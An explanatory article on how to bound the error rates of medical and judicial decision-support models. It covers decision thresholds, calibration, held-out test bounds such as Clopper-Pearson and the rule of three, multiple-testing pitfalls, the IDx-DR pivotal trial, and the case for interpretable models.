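# Error-probability guarantees and the case for interpretable models in medical and judicial decision support

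## What are medical and judicial decision-support models, and what does it mean to bound their errors?

Medical and judicial decision-support models are computer programs that give a prediction or recommendation about a particular case to the doctor, judge or other official who makes the decision. To build most of them, a developer gathers records of old cases with known outcomes, such as whether a tumour proved malignant or whether police rearrested a released prisoner, and fits a model that estimates the outcome of a new case from its facts. Bounding the model's errors means setting the highest error rate its users will accept and then proving from data, with a stated chance of being wrong, that its error rate stays below that limit.

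### The systems

Diagnostic image readers analyse medical scans. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with a program named Vara MG. The program tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal". If a radiologist marked one of the most suspicious examinations as clear, the program showed an alert outlining the suspect region, and the radiologist accepted or rejected it. Among the women screened with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, of which 204 turned out to be cancers. Radiologists also found cancer in 20 examinations that the program had tagged "normal".

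Risk scores are calculated from records. A hospital may use one to estimate each patient's chance of dying during the stay or of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection.

Doctors also put diagnostic questions to general language models, which take a prose description of the patient and answer in prose. O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) reports an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, in which 81% used AI at work and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of hard diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, in a study summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a diagnostic system built on language models got 83% of very hard published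 cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

The most common decision-support model in the criminal courts is probably the risk score for bail, sentencing or parole, which estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial product. Risk scores are much older than machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces them to at least 1928, when the Burgess model gave parole candidates points towards a predicted violation for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

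Forensic software, by contrast, is used for questions about the past. Samples from a crime scene often mix the DNA of several people, and "probabilistic genotyping" programs compute how much better the mixture fits the hypothesis that a suspect contributed to it than the hypothesis that a stranger did. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) lists this software among the main uses of AI in criminal justice, along with risk scores, facial recognition and predictive policing. Judges have disagreed over whether the defence may examine the software's code.

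### From a patient's chart to a decision

The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, is a useful running example because many hospitals use it and outsiders have studied it closely. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were running the model's second version in August 2025.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns an emergency department patient's current record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. The model is a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones.

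A score does nothing until someone sets a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems and set the threshold in each at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases. That score was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. So a 20 would have raised an alert in one place and passed without notice in the other. (Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, so a 20 need not mean the same thing in both.)

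A nurse or doctor then sees the alert, looks at the patient, and orders cultures and antibiotics, decides to wait, or dismisses the alert. Dismissing it would usually have been right, because between 13% and 26% of the encounters flagged at Wong and colleagues' thresholds involved sepsis.

Bail and parole decisions follow much the same path. A model turns a questionnaire or criminal record into a score and compares it with a threshold, and a judge or parole board makes the decision. Unless someone builds in a score and a threshold, a language model gives the doctor only an answer, which the doctor can accept or reject based on how persuasive it is.

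### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. A *false positive* is a healthy patient the model flags, and a *false negative*, or miss, is an ill patient it doesn't flag. The invented counts below show one model at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
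| High | 20 | 30 | 20 | 930 | 95% | 60% |
| Low | 45 | 5 | 190 | 760 | 80.5% | 10% |

At the high threshold, the model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients but misses most of those who are ill. A program that flagged nobody would have the same 95% accuracy. This happens whenever the condition is rare, because most of the correct answers come from healthy patients. Lowering the threshold identifies 25 more ill patients but adds 170 false alarms, so accuracy falls.

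*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. With the threshold at a 10% probability, ADNEX classified only about 79% of 894 women correctly, but it missed just 20 of the 434 cancers, under 5%. Most of its errors were the 164 women with benign tumours whom it put in the high-risk group. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessarily large operation. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want the threshold to be chosen on medical grounds. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unneeded operations for every needed one.

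Medical papers usually report *sensitivity*, the share of ill people the test flags (100% minus the miss rate), and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. Either can describe the software alone or the software together with its users. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI-supported figures describe radiologists working with the software, so they don't give the software's own error rate.

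To judge a model without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". If every ill patient is paired with every healthy one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, so an AUC of 0.9 would mean that 42,750 of them are in the right order.

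The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC of 0.91 unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for the larger operation. The probabilities would no longer be calibrated. A *calibrated probability* matches how often the event happens, so about 10% of patients given a 10% risk turn out to be ill. ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated, since the women in the study had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities added up to. A model can also be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for telling patients apart, as it would be if it gave each of the 1,000 patients a 5% risk.

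All of these measures depend on agreeing what counts as a case and what counts as being ill. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's model against three accepted definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 encounters. The definitions yielded 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same product had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they counted each prediction. Courts have a similar problem, since a model fitted to arrests predicts arrests, which are not the same as crimes.

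### The form of a guarantee

Any count of errors comes from a sample. The quantity that matters to the next patient or defendant is the *true error rate*, the share of errors the model would make over the whole population it is used on. Nobody can observe it directly. A guarantee is a statement about this hidden number, and its usual form is:

*With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most α.*

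Alpha (α) is the error limit, which the user sets in advance. Delta (δ) is the failure probability, the chance that the procedure wrongly certifies that the limit is met. If a hospital wants a sepsis alarm that misses at most 10% of cases, and will tolerate a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong, then α is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. The procedure chooses the alarm's threshold using a *calibration set*, meaning labelled cases kept out of the model's training. By bad luck those cases might be unusually easy, and the procedure would then set the threshold too high, so that the alarm misses more than 10% of cases. Delta limits the chance of this. If 100 such hospitals each drew their own calibration set and followed the same procedure, on average no more than five would end up with an alarm that misses over 10% of cases, and they would have no way of knowing it.

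The probability in the statement therefore applies to the procedure and the draw of calibration cases, not to whether a given patient's result is wrong. The limit also covers only the type of error specified. An alarm that rings for everyone meets any limit on misses because it misses no one. The proof also assumes that future cases are statistically similar to the calibration cases.

A good test score is weaker than a guarantee. If a system gets 83% of a set of published cases right, that figure describes those cases and sets no limit on errors for patients in a particular clinic. Performance can differ substantially between settings. For the first version of Epic's sepsis model, the company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies and found 0.65. A confidence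 interval around a test score is closer to a guarantee because it accounts for chance variation in the sample, but it usually only describes the performance a model has already achieved. With a guarantee, the limit is set first, and the developer must adjust the threshold or have the model pass more cases to a person until the limit can be proved.

A model's stated confidence is different from a bound on its errors. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the sepsis model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. When a language model adds "I am 90% sure" to a diagnosis, that statement is also generated text, and only a comparison with many known outcomes can show whether diagnoses with that label are right 90% of the time. Even a well-calibrated probability does not limit errors. If a doctor sends home everyone with a calibrated 8% risk, about 8% of them will be ill.

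### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

A guarantee of this form concerns a model's inputs and outputs, so it can hold even if nobody understands the model. Separate terms describe whether people understand a model.

A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, separates two causes. Some models are too complicated for anyone to comprehend, as deep neural networks usually are, and others are secret because a company owns them. Outsiders can at least see which variables a complicated public model uses and probe its parts, but they may not even be able to run a simple model that is secret. Both versions of Epic's sepsis model are proprietary. The first was a form of logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, and the second is a much more complicated ensemble of trees. Epic makes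 the details of the second version's development available to its customers but not to the public.

An *interpretable model* is one built in a form that lets its users follow how it reaches each output. Garrett and Rudin call this a "glass box". The form varies with the field, and Rudin doubts that a single definition could cover every case. For records with a few meaningful variables, it may be a short list of rules. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm found in data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Anyone can apply it by hand. Another common form is the point score, in which each fact adds or subtracts a small whole number and the total corresponds to a risk. Physicians have drawn up hundreds of these. Image models need a different form because rules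 about pixels would not help users. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a head with a head, and adding up the similarities. It displays the same comparisons that it uses in this calculation.

A *post hoc explanation* is a separate account, produced afterwards, of why a black box gave an output. Often it is a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the black box, and it has its own error rate, which is how often the two disagree. For images, it is typically a saliency map, which colours the regions that most affected the result. A third kind describes a change that would have reversed the outcome, as when a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt and higher savings. In each case, the black box is unchanged and still makes the predictions.

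## Why do some medical and court decisions need an upper limit on error?

Medical and judicial errors often cause severe and permanent harm. This is a reason for hospitals and courts to set an upper limit on their software's error rate, as well as choosing the software that does best on average. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. In court, a person detained by mistake can lose months that a later release doesn't restore.

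The harm also falls on people who did not choose the risk. Patients rarely know which software their hospital runs, and the people who pick it may weigh the errors differently from those who suffer them. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient judged one needless restraint to be as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median doctor judged one such failure to be as bad as seven needless restraints.

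Models can also repeat their errors. If a doctor overlooks an unusual case of sepsis, a colleague may catch it, but if a model misses one, a second hospital running the same model may well miss that patient too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes the general point that a second reader improves safety only if it fails on different cases from the first. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger of shared algorithms is exaggerated. Their main example is hiring, where a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The number of missed sepsis cases is not fixed in this way. They also argue that the faults of a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove, which applies to medicine too if somebody measures those faults.

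Sharing a certificate also means that the hospitals' alarms can all be bad at once. If 100 hospitals rely on a single certificate with δ = 5%, instead of each certifying its own alarm, there is up to a 5% chance that all of them have a bad alarm.

The last step in the argument is that nobody can weigh an unknown error rate against a benefit, and this one needs some arithmetic.

### Weighing one error against the other

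Let *p* be the probability that a patient is ill. Treating a healthy patient has a cost C_FP (a false positive), and failing to treat an ill one has a cost C_FN (a false negative). The expected cost of treating is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. The expected cost of not treating is *p* × C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when *p* × C_FN is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

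*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, brought this reasoning into medicine, along with a lower threshold below which even testing isn't worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much an ill patient gains from treatment and H is how much a healthy one loses. This is the same formula, with each cost defined as how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds look implausible compared with what doctors do.

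*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that pays for a CT scan when a patient with chest pain has at least a 2% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. This threshold makes sense if failing to scan a patient who needs it is 49 times as bad as a needless scan, since 1/(1 + 49) = 2%. At a 5% risk, the expected harm of not scanning equals that of 0.05 × 49 = 2.45 needless scans, compared with 0.95 for scanning, so the patient should get the scan. At a 1% risk, the figures are 0.49 and 0.99, so the patient should not.

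With the same weights, an unknown error rate can leave a hospital unable to tell whether it should buy a model. Suppose a hospital has 50 ill patients among 1,000, and its staff currently miss 8 of them and raise 100 false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, the weighted total is 8 × 49 + 100 = 492. A model on offer raises 190 false alarms. The hospital should buy it if it misses 10% of the ill patients, which gives a total of 435, but not if it misses 20%, which gives 680. A promising test score from somewhere else can't establish the model's miss rate at this hospital, but proof that it misses at most 12% there would be enough to justify buying it, as long as false alarms stay at 190 or below, because the total would then be below 492.

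In a criminal trial, a false positive is the conviction of an innocent person. If that is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%. This calculation ignores the value of correct verdicts, which also affects the threshold. Jellema considers an alternative that assigns a correct conviction a value of 1, a correct acquittal 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. C_FP is still 10, but C_FN is now 1 − (−1) = 2, so the threshold falls to 10/12, or about 83%. Other reasonable values give thresholds from 55% to 95%.

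The range of thresholds is even wider for preventive detention, which depends on predicting what a person will do. Jellema gets a threshold of 9% if failing to detain is ten times as bad as detaining needlessly (a few days' detention to prevent a murder), and 91% if detaining needlessly is ten times as bad as failing to detain (two years to prevent a minor assault). When researchers asked judges for their own thresholds for short-term psychiatric commitment, the answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

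### Blackstone's ratio

The figure of ten comes from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, it gives the 91% threshold. Many people instead read it as a target for the courts' results, with ten guilty people freed for every innocent person convicted. A court that applies the threshold perfectly can miss this target by any amount. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that the actual ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart from the innocent.

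Two hypothetical courts each try 1,000 defendants, using calibrated probabilities of guilt and the 91% threshold. In the first, 900 defendants have a 95% probability of guilt and 100 have a 10% probability. The court convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 10 are guilty. In the second, 100 defendants have a 99% probability and 900 have an 80% probability. The court convicts the 100, of whom one is innocent, and acquits the 900, of whom 720 are guilty.

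So a decision threshold can't serve as an error limit. If the probabilities are calibrated, the expected share of innocent people among those convicted is at most one in eleven. But the threshold doesn't cap an innocent defendant's chance of conviction, which is 45 in 135 in the first court and 1 in 181 in the second.

Some scholars criticize the ratio even as an ideal. Kaplow, in *Burden of Proof*, imagines doctors choosing treatments by a fixed ratio of untreated sick people to needlessly treated healthy ones. He calls the idea "confused, indeed absurd", because a doctor should consider how each outcome would affect the patient. Laudan, in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), would rather compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming the victim of someone a court falsely acquitted. That comparison seems better for decision-support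 software too, because it considers risks to people rather than the ratio between two kinds of error.

### When the most likely answer hides the risk

Applying a threshold requires the probability of the harmful outcome, but many medical models report only the most likely diagnosis. Humpherys and Jones use hypothetical numbers to show how this can affect a patient with chest pain.

| Cause | Probability for this patient | Risk of death or cardiac arrest in 30 days | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
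|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroesophageal disease (such as reflux) | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 20 |

Patients with gastroesophageal disease, the leading diagnosis, face a risk of 0.1%. Multiplying each diagnosis's probability by its risk and adding the results gives an overall risk of 5.57%, more than fifty times as high. Under its 2% rule, the insurer would deny the scan based on the first figure and approve it based on the second. Aortic dissection has only a 4% probability but accounts for over a third of the expected deaths and arrests.

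Humpherys and Jones's other example uses BI-RADS, the system radiologists use to grade breast images. Category 3 means "probably benign", with a cancer risk of at most about 2%, and category 4A means low suspicion, with a risk above 2% and up to 10%. Suppose a model gives an image a 70% probability of being category 3 and a 30% probability of being 4A. If the cancer risks in the two categories are 1% and 6%, the label "category 3" implies a 1% risk, but weighting both risks by their probabilities gives 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. The risk stays above 2% until the model is 80% sure of category 3. Humpherys and Jones note that an error of half a percentage point in the category risks could eliminate the gap between 2.5% and 2%, and they do not suggest regrading the image.

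Reporting only the label causes two errors. It discards the rest of the distribution, so two patients with the same diagnosis at the same 70% confidence could have risks of 1.3% and 27.7%, depending on what makes up the other 30%. It also assigns a patient who probably has reflux the same risk as patients who actually have it, although the group that a model labels "reflux" includes patients whose dissections it missed. The weighted average requires that the model's probabilities be right for the patients it is used on, and that each diagnosis be about as dangerous for this patient as for others who have it. If the second condition fails, the average can be worse than a well-chosen label.

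This matters because a developer could prove a limit on the wrong kind of error. Reflux may well be the correct diagnosis here, so protecting the patient requires a limit on the share of patients with dangerous conditions whom the hospital sends home, rather than a limit on wrong diagnoses.

Courts also receive labels from risk tools. Jellema points out that these tools often report "high risk" without a probability, which hides somebody's judgement about how much risk is too much. The developers of one such tool, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, deliberately set it to err towards overestimating risk. A judge who doesn't know this may mistake that policy choice for a finding about the defendant.

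### Objections

Every doctor, judge and program makes errors, and an upper limit on error allows for some of them. A court that tolerated no false convictions would have to acquit everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* quotes Canada's Supreme Court as holding that proof beyond a reasonable doubt "does not involve proof to an absolute certainty".

The complaint that humans have never had to prove a limit is harder to answer. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) report that laypeople and lawyers differ so widely over what "reasonable doubt" means that one defendant may be convicted and another acquitted on nearly identical facts. Doctors have no certified maximum error rate either, and software already outperforms them on some tests, as in Microsoft's diagnostic study. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and clinical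 AI tools on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Following the advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and most severe errors were omissions. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI help than without, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

This objection is sound against a limit that ignores how well people do now. If radiologists miss 20% of cancers, refusing every program that can't prove a 1% miss rate would protect nobody. But the objection doesn't show that software needs no limit. A developer can test a fixed program on thousands of old cases, which is hardly possible with a doctor, and an error in a shared program affects far more people than one doctor's error. The sensible benchmark is the current human rate for each kind of error. This works in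 much of medicine but is far less useful in criminal trials, where, as Jellema notes, nobody knows how many defendants are actually guilty.

Refusing to use a tool can also harm people. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following even the worst system. Doctors without software still act, so the trial with physicians is the fairer comparison, and it also favours the software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians using an alert tool learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them, a benefit that would be lost under a ban. Tightening a limit has drawbacks too. In *Green Shielding* (2026), language models told to include dangerous diagnoses they had been leaving out did include more of them, but their lists became so long that they were much less useful.

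### Which uses need a limit

The case for a limit on missed cases is strongest where no one reviews a negative output, because the hospital or insurer then misses every case the program misses. Examples would be a program that clears mammograms no radiologist will read, one that sends patients with chest pain home, or an insurer's rule that refuses a scan.

A limit on false positives matters most when a positive output leads to an irreversible action, such as major surgery or a prosecution based on a DNA match. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* warns that errors can concentrate among the people acted on even when average accuracy is high, so the limit should hold within that group.

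Bail, parole and preventive detention decisions need limits on both wrongful detention and wrongful release. Either error can ruin the life of someone who had no say in the decision, and a tool could meet a limit on just one of them by always giving the same answer. Some American commitment laws already come close to such a guarantee by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is "likely" to do serious harm. Jellema cites the legal scholar Vars, who calculated that, for one risk instrument, a court would need a predicted risk of at least 65% to be 90% confident that a person's true risk was above 50%.

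Fewer errors on average, with each error weighted by the harm it does, is enough when software only adds a prompt to care that would happen anyway. Examples include a sepsis alert for a nurse who checks every patient regardless, and a language model that suggests further diagnoses to a doctor. If the software misses something, the patient is no worse off than without it. But once the nurse starts to take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis, a miss can leave the patient worse off, so the alert needs an upper limit on its misses.

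## How many test cases does it take to prove that a model's error rate is low?

The simplest way to prove an upper limit on a model's error rate is a held-out test, which means running the finished model on labelled cases that played no part in building it and counting the mistakes. If there are none, 29 cases are enough to prove with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10%, and about 3,000 cases are enough for 0.1%. These numbers are the same for a three-line rule and a neural network with billions of parameters, because the proof uses only the count of mistakes.

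### The held-out test

Suppose a model's true error rate is 10%, and the test cases are an independent random sample of the patients it will be used on. The model then has a 90% chance of getting each case right, so its chance of making no errors in 29 cases is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, and a model with a higher error rate has a lower chance. If a hospital accepts a model only after 29 cases without an error, a model with a true error rate of 10% or more therefore has less than a 5% chance of being accepted.

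The same reasoning works when the model makes some mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases is the sum, for *j* from 0 to *k*, of

C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* cases out of *n*. The *Clopper-Pearson* upper bound is the largest *p* for which this chance is still at least δ. At any higher error rate, so few errors would have been too unlikely. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, proves that the bound holds for every classifier and recommends it as the standard way to report test results. Many researchers instead report the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford's objection is that this interval has zero width when a model makes no errors, as if a handful of correct answers proved perfection.

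If the model makes no errors on *n* test cases, the exact upper bound on its error rate simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/*n*), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows for side effects in small trials. At δ = 5% this is very close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call it the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if a model makes no errors on 3,000 cases but only 100 of them are children, the upper limit is about 0.1% overall and about 3% for children.

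Every mistake raises the number of cases needed:

| Errors in the test | Cases needed to prove at most 10% | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

Only ill patients count as test cases when the goal is to limit missed diagnoses. About 3% of emergency encounters involved sepsis under the broadest of the three definitions that Dutta and colleagues used. A hospital would therefore need about 100,000 encounters to find 3,000 sepsis cases, and the model would have to detect all of them to prove a miss rate of at most 0.1%.

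A cruder bound has a simpler formula. *Hoeffding's inequality* implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is √(3.0/2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook, notes that any two of the margin, δ and *n* determine the third. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, but cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% takes less than twice as many. Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the test error, so it is wider than necessary for models that make few errors. After 1,000 cases without a mistake, it gives an upper limit of 3.9%, while the exact bound gives 0.3%. But Hoeffding's bound also covers errors graded on a scale from 0 to 1, such as a score for how much harm each mistake would do.

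All of these bounds hold only if the test cases are independent and come from the population the hospital will use the model on. Epic's sepsis model produces a score every 15 minutes, but 40 scores for one patient are not 40 independent cases. If the hospital's patients later change (distribution shift), the bound no longer applies to them.

### Fifteen errors in 877 answers

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 decision models and 15 configurations of ordinary language models on 1,273 exam questions from MedQA, a public collection. A decision model picks one of the options it receives and returns a probability for each, rather than writing prose. JEV, a decision model made by TypeSafe, gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 15 of those answers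 were wrong.

The accuracy Freyer and colleagues report corresponds to an error rate of 1.71%, with a 95% interval from 1.04% to 2.80%. At δ = 5%, the exact one-sided upper bound on the error rate is about 2.6%, and Hoeffding's is 5.8%.

The 2.6% limit is for exam questions like MedQA's, each of which lists four options, one of them correct, and supplies enough information to choose. A doctor can't conclude from it that when JEV is 90% sure about a patient, it is wrong less than 3% of the time. A real patient's record may not settle the diagnosis, and the doctor has no list of options that is certain to contain it. MedQA is also public, so JEV may have seen some of the questions in training, in which case they weren't really held out. The count also treats all wrong answers alike, whether or not they would have harmed a patient.

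The limit also doesn't cover the 396 questions on which JEV was less sure. JEV got 134 of those wrong, about a third, so a hospital using the 0.90 cutoff would need someone else to handle 31% of the questions. The cutoff doesn't carry over to other models either. At the same cutoff, Solar Decide Flash was wrong in 96 of 752 answers, or 12.8%. Even for JEV, the group of "sure" answers can change between runs. When Freyer and colleagues ran every question three times, the probability of JEV's chosen answer stayed the same for only 45% of them, so an answer at 0.89 in one run could be at 0.91 in the next.

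The bound is valid for the exam. To get a bound for patients, a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own records, and 877 cases is a manageable number.

### How a test loses its guarantee

The proof requires the developer to choose a model before seeing its results on the test cases. Even an honest developer can easily violate this requirement.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true error rate of 5%. Testing one version on 59 cases without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. But if the developer tests each version on its own 59 cases, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63%. Reporting only that version's result, with "95% confidence", would be badly misleading. Choosing among 20 thresholds for one model creates the same problem, because each threshold in effect makes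 a different model. If a researcher sets an alarm's threshold at the score that catches 60% of the sepsis cases in a dataset, the 60% is a result of that choice and doesn't prove that the alarm will catch 60% of cases in another dataset.

Adding cases until the model passes also invalidates the guarantee. A developer might plan on 29 cases, see one error, and extend the test to 46, where the table allows one error. Each test is valid alone, but together they give a model with a true error rate of 10% two chances to pass, and it would pass about 7% of the time.

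Dividing δ by the number of attempts fixes this. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). If each of the 20 versions has to pass at δ = 0.25% instead of 5%, the chance that any bad one passes is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This takes 117 error-free cases instead of 59, so allowing for 20 attempts only doubles the size of the test. The bound holds even if the attempts aren't independent, so the developer can use the same 117 cases for all 20 versions. But the count has to include every attempt, even those nobody wrote up.

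JEV's result also needs this correction if it is quoted because JEV had the lowest error rate of the 13 decision models. Dividing δ by 13 raises the exact upper limit from 2.6% to about 3.2%. The cutoff of 0.90 needs no correction, since Freyer and colleagues didn't choose it by looking at the test results. For their main results, they made 273 comparisons of accuracy between pairs of models. If the models were all equally good, about 14 of these comparisons would show a difference by chance at the usual 5% level. They therefore used Holm's method, which requires the strongest result to pass at 5%/273, the next at 5%/272, and so on. After this correction, 243 differences remained significant.

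The study was unregistered, and the researchers chose 11 of the 13 decision models after the first runs. That seems fine for a benchmark. But a company that wants to sell a diagnostic device has much stronger reasons to prefer one analysis over another, so regulators want these choices made in advance.

### A trial with its goals fixed in advance

The classic example is the trial of IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, without needing a specialist to read the images. For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices in 2017.

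The trial's goals were set beforehand, with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To succeed, the trial had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, each with at most a 2.5% chance of a false success. For missed cases, this is a guarantee with α = 25% and δ = 2.5%. An outside firm locked the software, with its threshold already set, and held the results in escrow so that the manufacturer, which paid for the study, couldn't access them. Independent graders classified each patient from better photographs without knowing the software's output.

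IDx-DR caught 173 of the 198 patients who had the disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 81.1%, so the miss rate was at most 18.9%, comfortably within the goal. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded 85% sensitivity. Their estimate of 87.2% did, but its confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial proved that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%.

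These counts leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. Forty of them lacked a complete reference grading. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, which still met the goal. The software rejected the other 33 people's photographs as too poor, and ten of those people had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the observed sensitivity from 87% to 83%. Whether they should count as misses depends on whether the clinic sends patients with rejected photographs to a specialist.

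A nearly identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference standard and partly to photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours of training. Tests on stored images from expert photographers would not have revealed the second problem.

The guarantee also holds only for the definition of disease used in the test, however many cases are tested. In a separate study of Dutch patients summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the images by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another.

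### Bounds from the training data

A held-out test uses up cases that could have improved the model, which is a serious loss when a disease is rare. A bound can be calculated from the training data instead, but training error alone is a poor guide to the error rate on new cases. *Machine Learning* gives the example of predicting from students' ID numbers whether their birthdays fall on even or odd dates. A flexible enough model can memorise the answer for every student in its training data, so its training error is zero, but it can only guess for everyone else.

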